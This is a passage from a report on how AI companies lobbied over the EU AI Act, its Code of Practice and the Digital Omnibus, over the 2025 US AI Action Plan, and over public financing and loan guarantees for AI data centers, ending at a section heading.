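| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft | No. Developers must publish a summary of their training content |
| Reject a separate tier for the most advanced models | Google | No. Models with "systemic risk" have extra safety duties |

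Companies largely got what they wanted on which AI systems count as high-risk, but had little success on disclosure. They also failed to stop the Act's top tier of rules for AI models. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, are presumed to fall in this tier. Developers of models in the tier must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

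The exemption for low-risk tools is probably the most valuable concession companies got, because each company decides for itself whether its tools qualify. More than 100 civil society organizations called the exemption a "dangerous loophole", and Parliament's own legal service criticized it. Negotiators kept it, but required companies that use it to document their reasoning and register the tools in a public database.

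A match between a company's request and the final text does not prove that the request caused it. Some lawmakers had their own doubts about the March plan. Axel Voss, a conservative German member of Parliament, said it "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". France had its own reasons to protect Mistral. Lobbyists may have given these politicians arguments and wording, but it is hard to tell what they would have done without the lobbying.

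### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in a few short articles and leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to write the Code. About 1,000 people took part through plenary sessions and working groups.

Model developers also got private workshops with the experts. About half of the companies invited were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. About 350 other organizations could not attend. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organizers told them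 that only minor changes were still possible by then.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the process could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. The workshops with developers also had a practical justification, since the experts needed to know which tests developers could run. But the other participants never received the minutes, so they could not check or answer what the companies had told the experts.

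The Code became weaker between its second and third drafts, and in two places the changes followed company requests closely:

- The second draft required developers to check for large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to make this optional, and the third draft did.
- Developers had to carry out copyright checks on datasets they got from others. Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

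The first of these is some of the best evidence of influence in this case, because the request was specific and the change came soon after it. But the drafters may have had a legal reason for the change, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. The same definition explicitly mentions harm to fundamental rights, though, so it did not require the change. Some of the members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to express "grave concern" that the drafts were watering it down, as reported in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

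In June 2025 the two campaign groups said they would complain to the European Ombudsman that consultancies helping to draft the Code of Practice had conflicts of interest, Euronews (2025) reported. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had worked with Microsoft on selling its AI assistant in France. Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting ended.

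The Commission needed companies to sign the Code because it was voluntary and would have no effect without signatories. Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without major changes. This threat was weaker than it looked because a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance another way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. Signing is probably easier for companies that expect to comply anyway.

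The final Code came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

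The Code seems to offer some protection, although campaigners' worst fear was that it would offer none. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) acknowledged complaints about access but expected the Code to be useful for governing advanced AI worldwide. The copyright chapter still requires signatories to respect website owners' machine-readable refusals when collecting training data. However, discrimination did not return to the list of risks that every signatory must always assess.

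### The Digital Omnibus

While the experts were finishing the Code, companies also tried to delay the rest of the Act. Mistral and other European firms asked in mid-2025 for a two-year delay, and the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. CCIA wanted the Act delayed until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes or technical standards were available. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, made a similar request for the high-risk rules. Meta wanted to pause implementation and enforcement, and the Trump administration also pressed for a pause.

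In November 2025 the Commission changed its mind and proposed the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the Act. The final version has been in force since July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
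| Stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Companies can generally keep selling a system without meeting the high-risk duties if it was on the market before those duties apply and its design does not change significantly. The 16-month delay therefore lets more hiring and credit systems stay outside the rules for years.

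Frontier developers gained relatively little from the delay. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The postponed high-risk duties fall mainly on companies that build tools for specific uses, including many European firms, although Microsoft and Google sell such tools too. However, developers of generative AI got four more months to add machine-readable marks to the output of existing systems. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) welcomed the easier timelines as help for "local players".

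The official reasons for the delay are mostly practical. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that turn the Act's general duties into steps engineers can follow, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. A company that meets the official standards is legally presumed to comply. The Omnibus says that starting on time would have raised costs more than was justified. This argument is fairly strong, because without standards each company would have to guess what a duty requires, and small firms can least afford the lawyers.

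The late standards do not fully explain the timing of the delay. By July 2025 it was already fairly clear that the standards would be late, but the Commission was still refusing a delay. In the following months the deadline got closer and political pressure grew, and the Commission had promised to simplify EU rules to make Europe more competitive. Companies also help write the standards. Civil society groups make up only 9% of the members of the committee responsible, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Companies' role in the drafting gives them some influence over when the standards are ready, but there is no evidence that they deliberately slowed the work.

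The two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, made the most detailed case for company influence. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's proposals for the AI Act and EU privacy law with lobbying papers. Seven of the eight major changes they examined were close matches for the positions of large technology companies, according to the summary in The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry*. This method is likely to exaggerate influence, because companies and trade groups make so many requests that any given change will usually match one, and the count leaves out requests that were unsuccessful, such as Meta's call for a general pause.

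Three of the eight changes concerned the AI Act. Parliament and the Council kept the delay and a wider permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Google had asked for this permission to cover all AI systems, and the final law allows such use only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The third change, which DigitalEurope and another trade group, Dot Europe, had both requested, would have abolished registration for systems whose makers had decided that they were not high-risk. The final law keeps registration, with a shorter form, because it remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

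Delays in technical standards cannot explain the attempt to abolish registration, since a company does not need a standard to fill in a form. Of the three changes, this one most suggests that the Commission was listening to the trade groups, though a general wish to cut paperwork could have led to the same proposal. It is also the one that lawmakers reversed. Parliament had sought to take whole product sectors, such as toys and medical devices, largely out of the high-risk rules. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026) reported "no support in the Council" for such a change, and only machinery moved to separate rules. The member governments that had weakened the foundation model rules in 2023 were defending the Act against Parliament in 2026. One law is not enough to determine how much the lobbying mattered, which is one reason some researchers compare many countries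 instead.

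## Company requests to the 2025 US AI Action Plan

On January 23, 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. Two weeks later, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) publicly invited suggestions from companies and anyone else. The government published the replies in April, and the official archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), holds 10,068 of them. Outsiders can therefore compare what each company requested with what it got, which was much harder with the EU's private workshops.

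OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each submitted 10 to 15 pages of proposals. All three asked the government to buy more AI and make data centers easier to build. They disagreed about chip exports. Anthropic made no request about state law or copyright.

### State law and liability

OpenAI (Lehane, 2025) proposed a voluntary partnership overseen by the Commerce Department. Participating companies would help the government learn about AI risks and could test their models at secure federal sites. In return, they would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier route to federal contracts and protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI cited 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and acknowledged that only Congress could grant the exemption.

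Under this proposal, a company could avoid binding state rules by joining a voluntary program. Two years earlier, Altman had wanted an agency that could revoke a company's license. Lehane did not specify how much testing a company would have to accept to keep its exemption, so it is hard to tell what the public would have received in exchange.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also called for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Google added that developers should not be responsible when customers or users misuse a model, because a developer often cannot see what a customer does with it. This argument is fair for a model that customers run on their own computers, but much weaker for a chatbot like Google's, where the company processes every request.

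In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued on behalf of startups (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025). It wanted the federal government to lead on AI models and the states to police harmful conduct. It said lawmakers should punish harmful uses and leave model development alone, since some startups have no lawyer on staff to deal with reporting rules.

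Anthropic (2025) wrote that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. Neither OpenAI nor Google proposed mandatory testing.

### Copyright

US law allows some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's permission under a doctrine called fair use. In early 2025 the New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and the courts had not settled whether fair use covers training AI models.

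OpenAI treated AI training on copyrighted material as a matter of national security. If Chinese developers could use any data and American companies had no fair use, OpenAI's Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." His proposals were milder than that warning. He wanted officials to influence copyright policy abroad, check how much data American firms could get, release more government data and weigh in on lawsuits. Meta went further and asked for an executive order declaring that training is fair use, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Such an order would have had limited force, because fair use is part of a statute that courts interpret.

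Lehane assumed that American companies would lose the data if they needed permission to use it. They might only have to pay for it, and Platformer called it absurd to suggest that this would let China win the race. Google argued more convincingly that negotiating with data owners is often slow and unpredictable. A model learns from the work of millions of people, many of them hard to find. This is less of an obstacle with large publishers, and OpenAI had already signed licenses with several of them.

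More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, told the White House that AI companies should negotiate licenses as other industries do. Like the companies, they had income at stake. Libraries had much less to gain but supported the companies' view. In *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Library Copyright Alliance urged that courts treat the copying needed for many AI activities as fair use.

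### Chips and open models

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced American chips fairly freely, most countries faced limits, and China and a few others could not buy them at all.

Anthropic wanted tighter chip export controls. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic thought smugglers might exploit this. Ten front companies ordering just under the limit could collect almost 17,000 chips. Anthropic also wanted to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for that market. The H20 is worse than the H100 at initial training but very good at generating text, and newer training methods involve generating a lot of it.

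OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but move most countries into the top one and abolish the caps on how many chips those countries could buy. Google complained that the rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". The French developer Mistral warned that too much chip regulation could push innovation to other countries, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*.

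The companies' positions on export controls match their business interests quite closely. Google rents out computing around the world, and OpenAI was looking for customers in as many countries as possible. Anthropic sells neither chips nor data center space, so strict controls would cost it little and hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic could still be right about smuggling. Google also wanted a better-funded export control office.

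Companies also disagreed about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta, whose Llama models were open-weight, told the White House that export controls on such models would let DeepSeek and other Chinese companies set the world's standard. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention the researchers who had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on "certain model weights" and reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when malicious intent was obvious. OpenAI took a middle position, wanting any controls on weights to protect American technology while helping American models spread.

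### Electricity and federal contracts

Anthropic suggested a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. It expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts by then. Google cited a projection that AI data centers worldwide would need nearly 40 more gigawatts in 2026 than in 2024.

Lehane wanted a law to expand power lines, gas pipelines and fiber, as ambitious as the 1956 act that built the interstate highways. He proposed exempting some AI projects from environmental review. He also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put some orders ahead of others, to get turbines and transformers to data centers sooner. Other buyers would presumably wait longer. Lehane noted that projects are delayed by disputes over which customers pay for new lines through higher bills, but he did not suggest who should pay. He also supported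 government guarantees and tax credits, a position OpenAI's executives had to explain at length later that year.

On purchasing, each company favored rules that suited its own products:

- OpenAI wanted a faster version of the federal security approval for cloud services, which took 12 to 18 months. Companies could qualify partly by having a model in the top 20 on a recognized test.
- Google wanted agencies to use several suppliers whose systems work together, and suggested acting against anticompetitive bundling. This would hurt established suppliers, probably including Microsoft.
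- Meta wanted agencies to use open models wherever possible.
- Anthropic wanted the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it.

Anthropic made the most security requests. It asked for classified channels between developers and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and new federal standards for protecting AI data centers. It also asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which Platformer described at the time as "being gutted".

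### What the plan adopted

On July 23, 2025, the administration released the plan and Trump signed three executive orders, on data center permits, AI exports and "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (Arnold & Porter, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). The table compares the requests with the plan (The White House, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025), the orders and related decisions up to that date. The last row is a request from outside the industry.

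| Request | Who made it | What the administration did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up permits and expand the grid | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Ordered faster permits and planned grid improvements | Adopted |
| Support open-weight models | Meta, a16z, Mistral | Gave them their own section of the plan | Adopted |
| Keep a federal body that tests models | Anthropic | Renamed it CAISI and gave it work on evaluations | Adopted |
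| Override state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Google, a16z | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funds, but accepted states' right to pass "prudent laws" | Partly adopted |
| Buy more AI, faster | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Agreed, but only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias" | Partly adopted |
| Help secure the right to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z | Included no section on copyright | Ignored |
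| Keep the tiers of the diffusion rule | OpenAI, Anthropic | Announced in May that it would rescind the rule | Contradicted |
| Stop H20 sales to China | Anthropic | Restricted them in April, then changed its mind in July | Contradicted |
| Enforce antitrust law against large firms | Mistral | Ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) existing cases, to drop theories that burden AI | Contradicted |
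| Expand shared computing for researchers | a16z, AI Alliance | Planned to build up the existing pilot | Adopted |
| Require bias assessments and energy efficiency | Greenlining Institute | Told officials to remove diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk | Contradicted |

Most companies were pleased with the plan. Joel Kaplan of Meta, who had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice that month, called the announcement "incredibly important", according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. Anthropic noted in *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards.

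The plan also included measures that companies had not requested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for a test of ideological neutrality, which gives officials a say in how models answer political questions. *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (Birnbaum, 2025) reported that Microsoft may have benefited from the FTC review. But Microsoft's requests, as summarized by PYMNTS, concern the grid, public data, worker training and security, not the FTC.

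### What a match can prove

Officials already wanted many of the things that companies requested, so the overlap shown in the table is weak evidence that companies wrote much of the plan. When OSTP asked for comments in February, it wanted the plan to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. The Department of Energy (2025) was exploring how to put data centers on its land months before the plan came out. Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported financing solutions "already proposed by this Administration".

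The administration's views may also have influenced how the companies framed their requests. Lehane opened with a quotation from Trump, and Google quoted Vice President Vance in its first paragraphs. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's success to justify policies they already wanted, and that Anthropic described the risks of AI in terms of national security.

Requests that did not obviously fit the administration's plans are better evidence of company influence. The companies did badly on copyright, where several of the largest wanted similar things and faced organized opposition. The strongest evidence for their influence is the plan's support for open-weight models, since VentureBeat's *Why open source AI became an American national priority* reported that it surprised many people. But companies were not the only supporters. Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute,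 put open innovation first among its four recommendations. AI Alliance (2025), a coalition of companies and research institutions, opposed export controls on open models and wanted the federal computing pilot for researchers made permanent. Garcia (2025), writing for the consumer group Public Knowledge, supported open models and the right to train on copyrighted work, along with public computing and transparency rules.

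Groups that wanted to restrain the industry had much less success. The *Comment Letter* from the Greenlining Institute, which works on racial and economic justice, argued that energy standards, bias assessments and transparency requirements are the foundation for innovation. The *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, proposed an entirely different approach to the plan. The administration seems to have accepted requests that fit its goals, whoever made them, and rejected most of the others.

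That is probably the best explanation of the pattern, but it doesn't rule out company influence, because companies may have helped shape the officials' goals. The venture capitalist David Sacks was one of the three officials who signed the plan. Company executives could also talk to the White House privately, and an archive of public comments doesn't record those conversations. The submissions meet part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture because they show what companies intended, but they don't show that the companies changed anyone's mind.

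### What happened to the adopted requests

Officials expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). They acted quickly on purchasing, making Meta's Llama models available to every federal agency in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Offers Llama to Feds to Speed Government AI Adoption*. That helped Meta, though agencies may not use the models.

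Companies were still asking the government to support open-weight models a year later. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, urged the United States to build a strong open ecosystem. Nvidia gains from the spread of open-weight models, whoever makes them, because it sells chips to anyone who runs them. The government had at least not restricted these models, and the secret testing framework of August 2026 reportedly covers only closed ones.

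Meta's own commitment to open models had been less steady. It returned to them in August 2026 with the Glimmer series, which it trained using Muse Spark, a larger model that it kept proprietary. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. At the release, Zuckerberg argued that American developers face disadvantages against Chinese rivals, including in training data, and that policy should reduce them. Meta had also asked for help with data in its submission 17 months earlier.

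In September 2025 the Department of Energy asked states and businesses how it should use federal grants and loans to strengthen the grid, but Republicans in Congress had just cut some of those programs, according to *DOE seeks input on shoring up grid for data centers* (Dabbs, 2025). The same month OSTP (2025) carried out the plan's first recommendation by asking the public which federal rules hold back AI, which gave companies another chance to make requests. In its reply that October, OpenAI (2025) praised the Energy Department for moving to streamline state-by-state processes, which it called one of the biggest barriers to building energy infrastructure for AI. Faster approvals cost the government little, but OpenAI also wanted federal help with the much larger problem of paying for the data centers and power plants.

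## Public money and loan guarantees for data centers

Lehane sent OpenAI's October 2025 letter to Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP. He warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. Most of his remedies, such as faster permits and simpler security reviews, would have cost taxpayers little. But he also asked for public money, and within two weeks the White House publicly ruled out a bailout.

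### What OpenAI asked for

The most expensive request came from OpenAI, which wanted the White House to work with Congress on extending the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to AI data centers, AI servers, grid equipment such as transformers, and the chip industry's suppliers. Congress created the credit in 2022 to bring chip factories back to the United States. It returns 35% of what a company invests in a factory, in cash if the company owes too little tax to use the full credit.

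Lehane also wanted grants, loans or loan guarantees for companies that make copper, electrical steel, transformers and other things that data centers need. He did not ask for loan guarantees for OpenAI or for data centers.

OpenAI wrote that its data center project, Stargate, had plans for more than $400 billion of investment over three years. If all of that had qualified, the tax credit would have been $140 billion. The real figure would have been lower, since some costs probably wouldn't have qualified, and partners such as Oracle would presumably have collected part of the credit. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta could also have claimed it for their own data centers.

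### The backstop dispute

On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in a Wall Street Journal interview that the company needed huge investment to buy the latest chips before its competitors did. She hoped for help from banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources. Asked to explain, she mentioned "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar said "Exactly", according to Blaze Media's *Trump tech czar slams OpenAI scheme for federal 'backstop' on spending*.

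She retreated that night, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". The next morning Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he didn't think anyone had asked for a bailout.

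In a post that afternoon, quoted in CIOL (2025), Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," and said that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, "we should fail". He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. Investors had good reason to ask who would pay for OpenAI's plans, because it expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion but had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year.

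On November 7, unnamed officials said a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Business Day (2025) reported that Altman repeated the request for the tax credit the same day.

Altman's denial was consistent with the October letter, but it doesn't explain Friar's answer. She was talking about how OpenAI would pay for chips, not about a guarantee for a factory that makes them. She may have misspoken, or she may have described an idea that the company dropped once people objected. OpenAI's support for government guarantees in its March submission makes the second explanation a little more plausible.

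Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, overstated OpenAI's request in a November 18 letter to Sacks and Kratsios (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She wrote that OpenAI wanted to use the Defense Production Act for guarantees or grants that could prop up its data center investments, but Lehane had suggested that law for makers of metals and grid parts. She was right about the tax credit, which would have subsidized data centers directly.

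### How a guarantee moves risk

Suppose a company borrows $100 billion to build data centers, and lenders want 8% interest because the company might not repay them. If the government guarantees the debt, the lenders face almost no risk and might accept 5%. The company then saves $3 billion a year.

The public now carries the risk of default. If the chance of default is 2% a year and selling the data centers recovers half of the $100 billion debt, the average cost to taxpayers is 2% × 50% × $100 billion, or $1 billion a year.

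The company gains $3 billion a year from the guarantee, and the public loses $1 billion a year on average. The $2 billion difference exists partly because lenders charge extra for the risk that defaults will come when the rest of their loans are doing badly. Taxpayers take on that risk without being paid for it. The government may be able to bear it at somewhat lower cost than a bank, because it can spread a loss over many people and many years. It could also charge a fee. A fee of $1 billion a year would cover the average loss, and one of $3 billion would leave the company with no benefit.

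Averages are also a poor guide because AI companies depend on the same customers and buy the same chips, so they could default at the same time. If the $100 billion were spread over many borrowers and 40% of it defaulted in one year, the public would lose $20 billion at the same recovery rate. In a crash, the recovery rate would probably fall too, since many owners would be selling used chips at once. If lenders recovered only a quarter, the loss would be $30 billion, probably in a year when tax revenue was also falling.

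Friar also mentioned a second benefit, that a guarantee lets a company borrow more against the same project. If lenders cover $80 billion of a $100 billion project instead of $60 billion, the owners' stake falls from $40 billion to $20 billion. The owners still keep all the profit if the project works but lose half as much if it doesn't, which gives them a reason to take bigger risks.

In this example, the tax credit would cost more than a guarantee. On a $100 billion data center it could be worth $35 billion, almost 12 years of the interest savings from a guarantee, and taxpayers would pay it whether or not the project succeeded. Its advantage is that the public would know the cost when the project is built.

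### What the government gave instead

OpenAI does not seem to have received the wider credit by December 2026. But the administration helped AI companies, mostly by lending to the power companies that supply them.

The main lender is an Energy Department office now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing. It lends at slightly above the Treasury's borrowing rate. By July 2026 it had more than $250 billion in available lending authority and had put $30 billion into utilities, according to Power Magazine's *DOE Closes $3.26 Billion Transmission Loan to AEP Texas*. The office's plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions the need to "win the AI race", as Mondaq's *DOE’s New Strategic Plan Sets An Expansive Course For Energy Dominance Financing* noted.

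The figures below come from Rigzone's *AEP Texas Secures $3.26B DOE Loan* (2026), The Vanguard USA's *DOE closes $5.1 billion loan package for Alliant Energy* (2026) and *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear uprates* (2026), and Walton's *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors* (2026).

| Borrower | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Company's utilities in Georgia and Alabama | Up to $26.54 billion | Build or upgrade over 16 gigawatts of power, plus 1,300 miles of lines and grid projects | Agreed, February 2026 |
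| Builders of 10 large nuclear reactors | $17.5 billion | New reactors | Offered, June 2026 |
| Alliant Energy | $5.1 billion | Gas plants and storage in Iowa and Wisconsin | Closed, October 2026 |
| Constellation | Up to $5 billion | More output from eight nuclear plants | Conditional, October 2026 |
| AEP Texas | Up to $3.26 billion | About 2,800 miles of power lines | Closed, July 2026 |

Borrowers have to repay these loans, and Power Magazine observed that they are not subsidies in the conventional sense. Borrowers benefit from the lower interest rate. Southern expects to save over $300 million a year, about 1.1% of the sum it borrowed. That is much less than the three percentage points in the example above, because utilities are safer borrowers than AI companies. Regulators usually let utilities recover their costs from customers, so households could end up paying if utilities build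 for data centers that never open.

It is hard to know how much of this building would have happened anyway. Google and Amazon had already signed 20-year agreements supporting more than $7 billion of work at Constellation's plants. That work would add nearly all the capacity the federal loan would finance. Constellation's chief executive said the loan could help the company "move faster and go further". That may be true, but it suggests the loan was not essential.

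The government has also bought shares in chipmakers. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion in funding that it had promised Intel but not yet paid into a 9.9% stake, according to UA.News' *Trump considers US government stake in Nvidia*. It later agreed to take about 2% of GlobalFoundries. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, which cites the Cato Institute for that count, reported that Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia. Altman reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026). That idea is related to the public wealth fund in OpenAI's industrial policy paper.

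If the government owns shares in a company, taxpayers profit when the company does well, which usually isn't the case with a loan guarantee. But owning shares also gives officials a reason to favor that company over its competitors. Tad DeHaven of Cato compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

Other kinds of support are harder to add up:

- In mid-2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.
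- The Energy Department chose four of its own sites in July 2025 for private AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.
- The July 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the whole cost of servers in the year they buy them. A deduction is worth most to profitable companies such as Microsoft, which may be one reason why OpenAI wanted a credit.
- Many states exempt data centers from sales tax. Virginia, which has more of them than any other state, gave up roughly $900 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Operators replace servers every few years, so these exemptions keep costing money long after a building opens.

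In late 2026 Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large permitting bill. The Senate approved it on November 19 and the House on December 1, and Trump had pledged to sign it. It shortens the timelines for power lines, pipelines and power plants, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. The bill is not mainly about AI, but Blum (2026) pointed out in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that power is the biggest obstacle to new data centers. OpenAI had asked for many changes of this kind. Oregon's two Democratic senators held up the Senate vote while they pushed for amendments, including a ban on data centers on public land (ABC News, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026).

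The law also directs regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the law's sponsors, estimated that data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, around $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

The law requires utilities to get "reasonable financial assurances" that they can recover the costs, but it does not make developers pay in advance, according to Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. They add that the legal owner of a data center is often a shell company, set up partly to protect the large company behind it. A cash deposit or a bank's promise to pay would survive a bankruptcy, but a promise from the shell company probably wouldn't.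 Whether developers will really pay therefore depends largely on what regulators accept as reasonable.

### Bailout talk in the autumn of 2026

The argument about a bailout came back when AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer called the permitting bill a "covert bailout", a term the law professor Cheryl Block used for help whose purpose is hidden, such as looser rules or tax relief. Their examples included a signal from the Securities and Exchange Commission that it would exempt some data center debt from important requirements. This definition is very broad, and supporters of the permitting law also wanted it for wind farms and gas pipelines. Parts of the law raise costs for AI companies.

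The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, urged lawmakers on November 20 to rule out any rescue. Its director, Jeff Hauser, said the message should be "not one dollar more", according to Common Dreams' *Not One Dollar*. Some conservatives agreed. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, compared the data center boom to the banks of 2008 and complained that Republicans were leading the way to another rescue.

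Horowitz cited an International Monetary Fund analysis of circular financing, in which chip and cloud companies invest in their own customers, who then borrow to buy more from them. The analysis found 14 such deals since 2023, with about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt. Nvidia's latest accounts also listed up to $118 billion in guarantees. Private guarantees therefore now provide some of the support that Friar had wanted from the government. Nvidia's shareholders bear that risk, which is better for taxpayers as long as Nvidia stays healthy. But a fall in AI spending would strain Nvidia most just when its customers were likely to need the guarantees.

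Administration officials played down the danger. CBS News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026) quoted Bessent as describing "near unlimited demand" for Nvidia's chips. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that AI companies were "really printing money". Mint's *AI boom replicating a dot-com bubble* noted that Anthropic had reported $6.6 billion in operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026, but an operating loss of nearly $1.3 billion.

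In the closest thing to a rescue, which involved no public money, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned in a scandal on November 12. The board reinstated him on November 23, and the company gained nearly $1 trillion in market value that day. The former labor secretary Robert Reich said that Nvidia had "officially been deemed too big to fail", according to Common Dreams' *Too Big to Fail* (2026).

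If lenders expected the government to rescue AI companies in general, those companies could borrow cheaply without a formal guarantee. This does not seem to have happened for the weaker ones. Bonds from CoreWeave, a cloud company with about $50 billion in debt, yielded almost 18%, and lenders would not demand that much interest from a borrower they expected the government to save. The companies most likely to fail would gain most from a federal guarantee, since they pay the highest interest. As of early December, no large AI company appears to have asked for a rescue.

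### Arguments for and against public support

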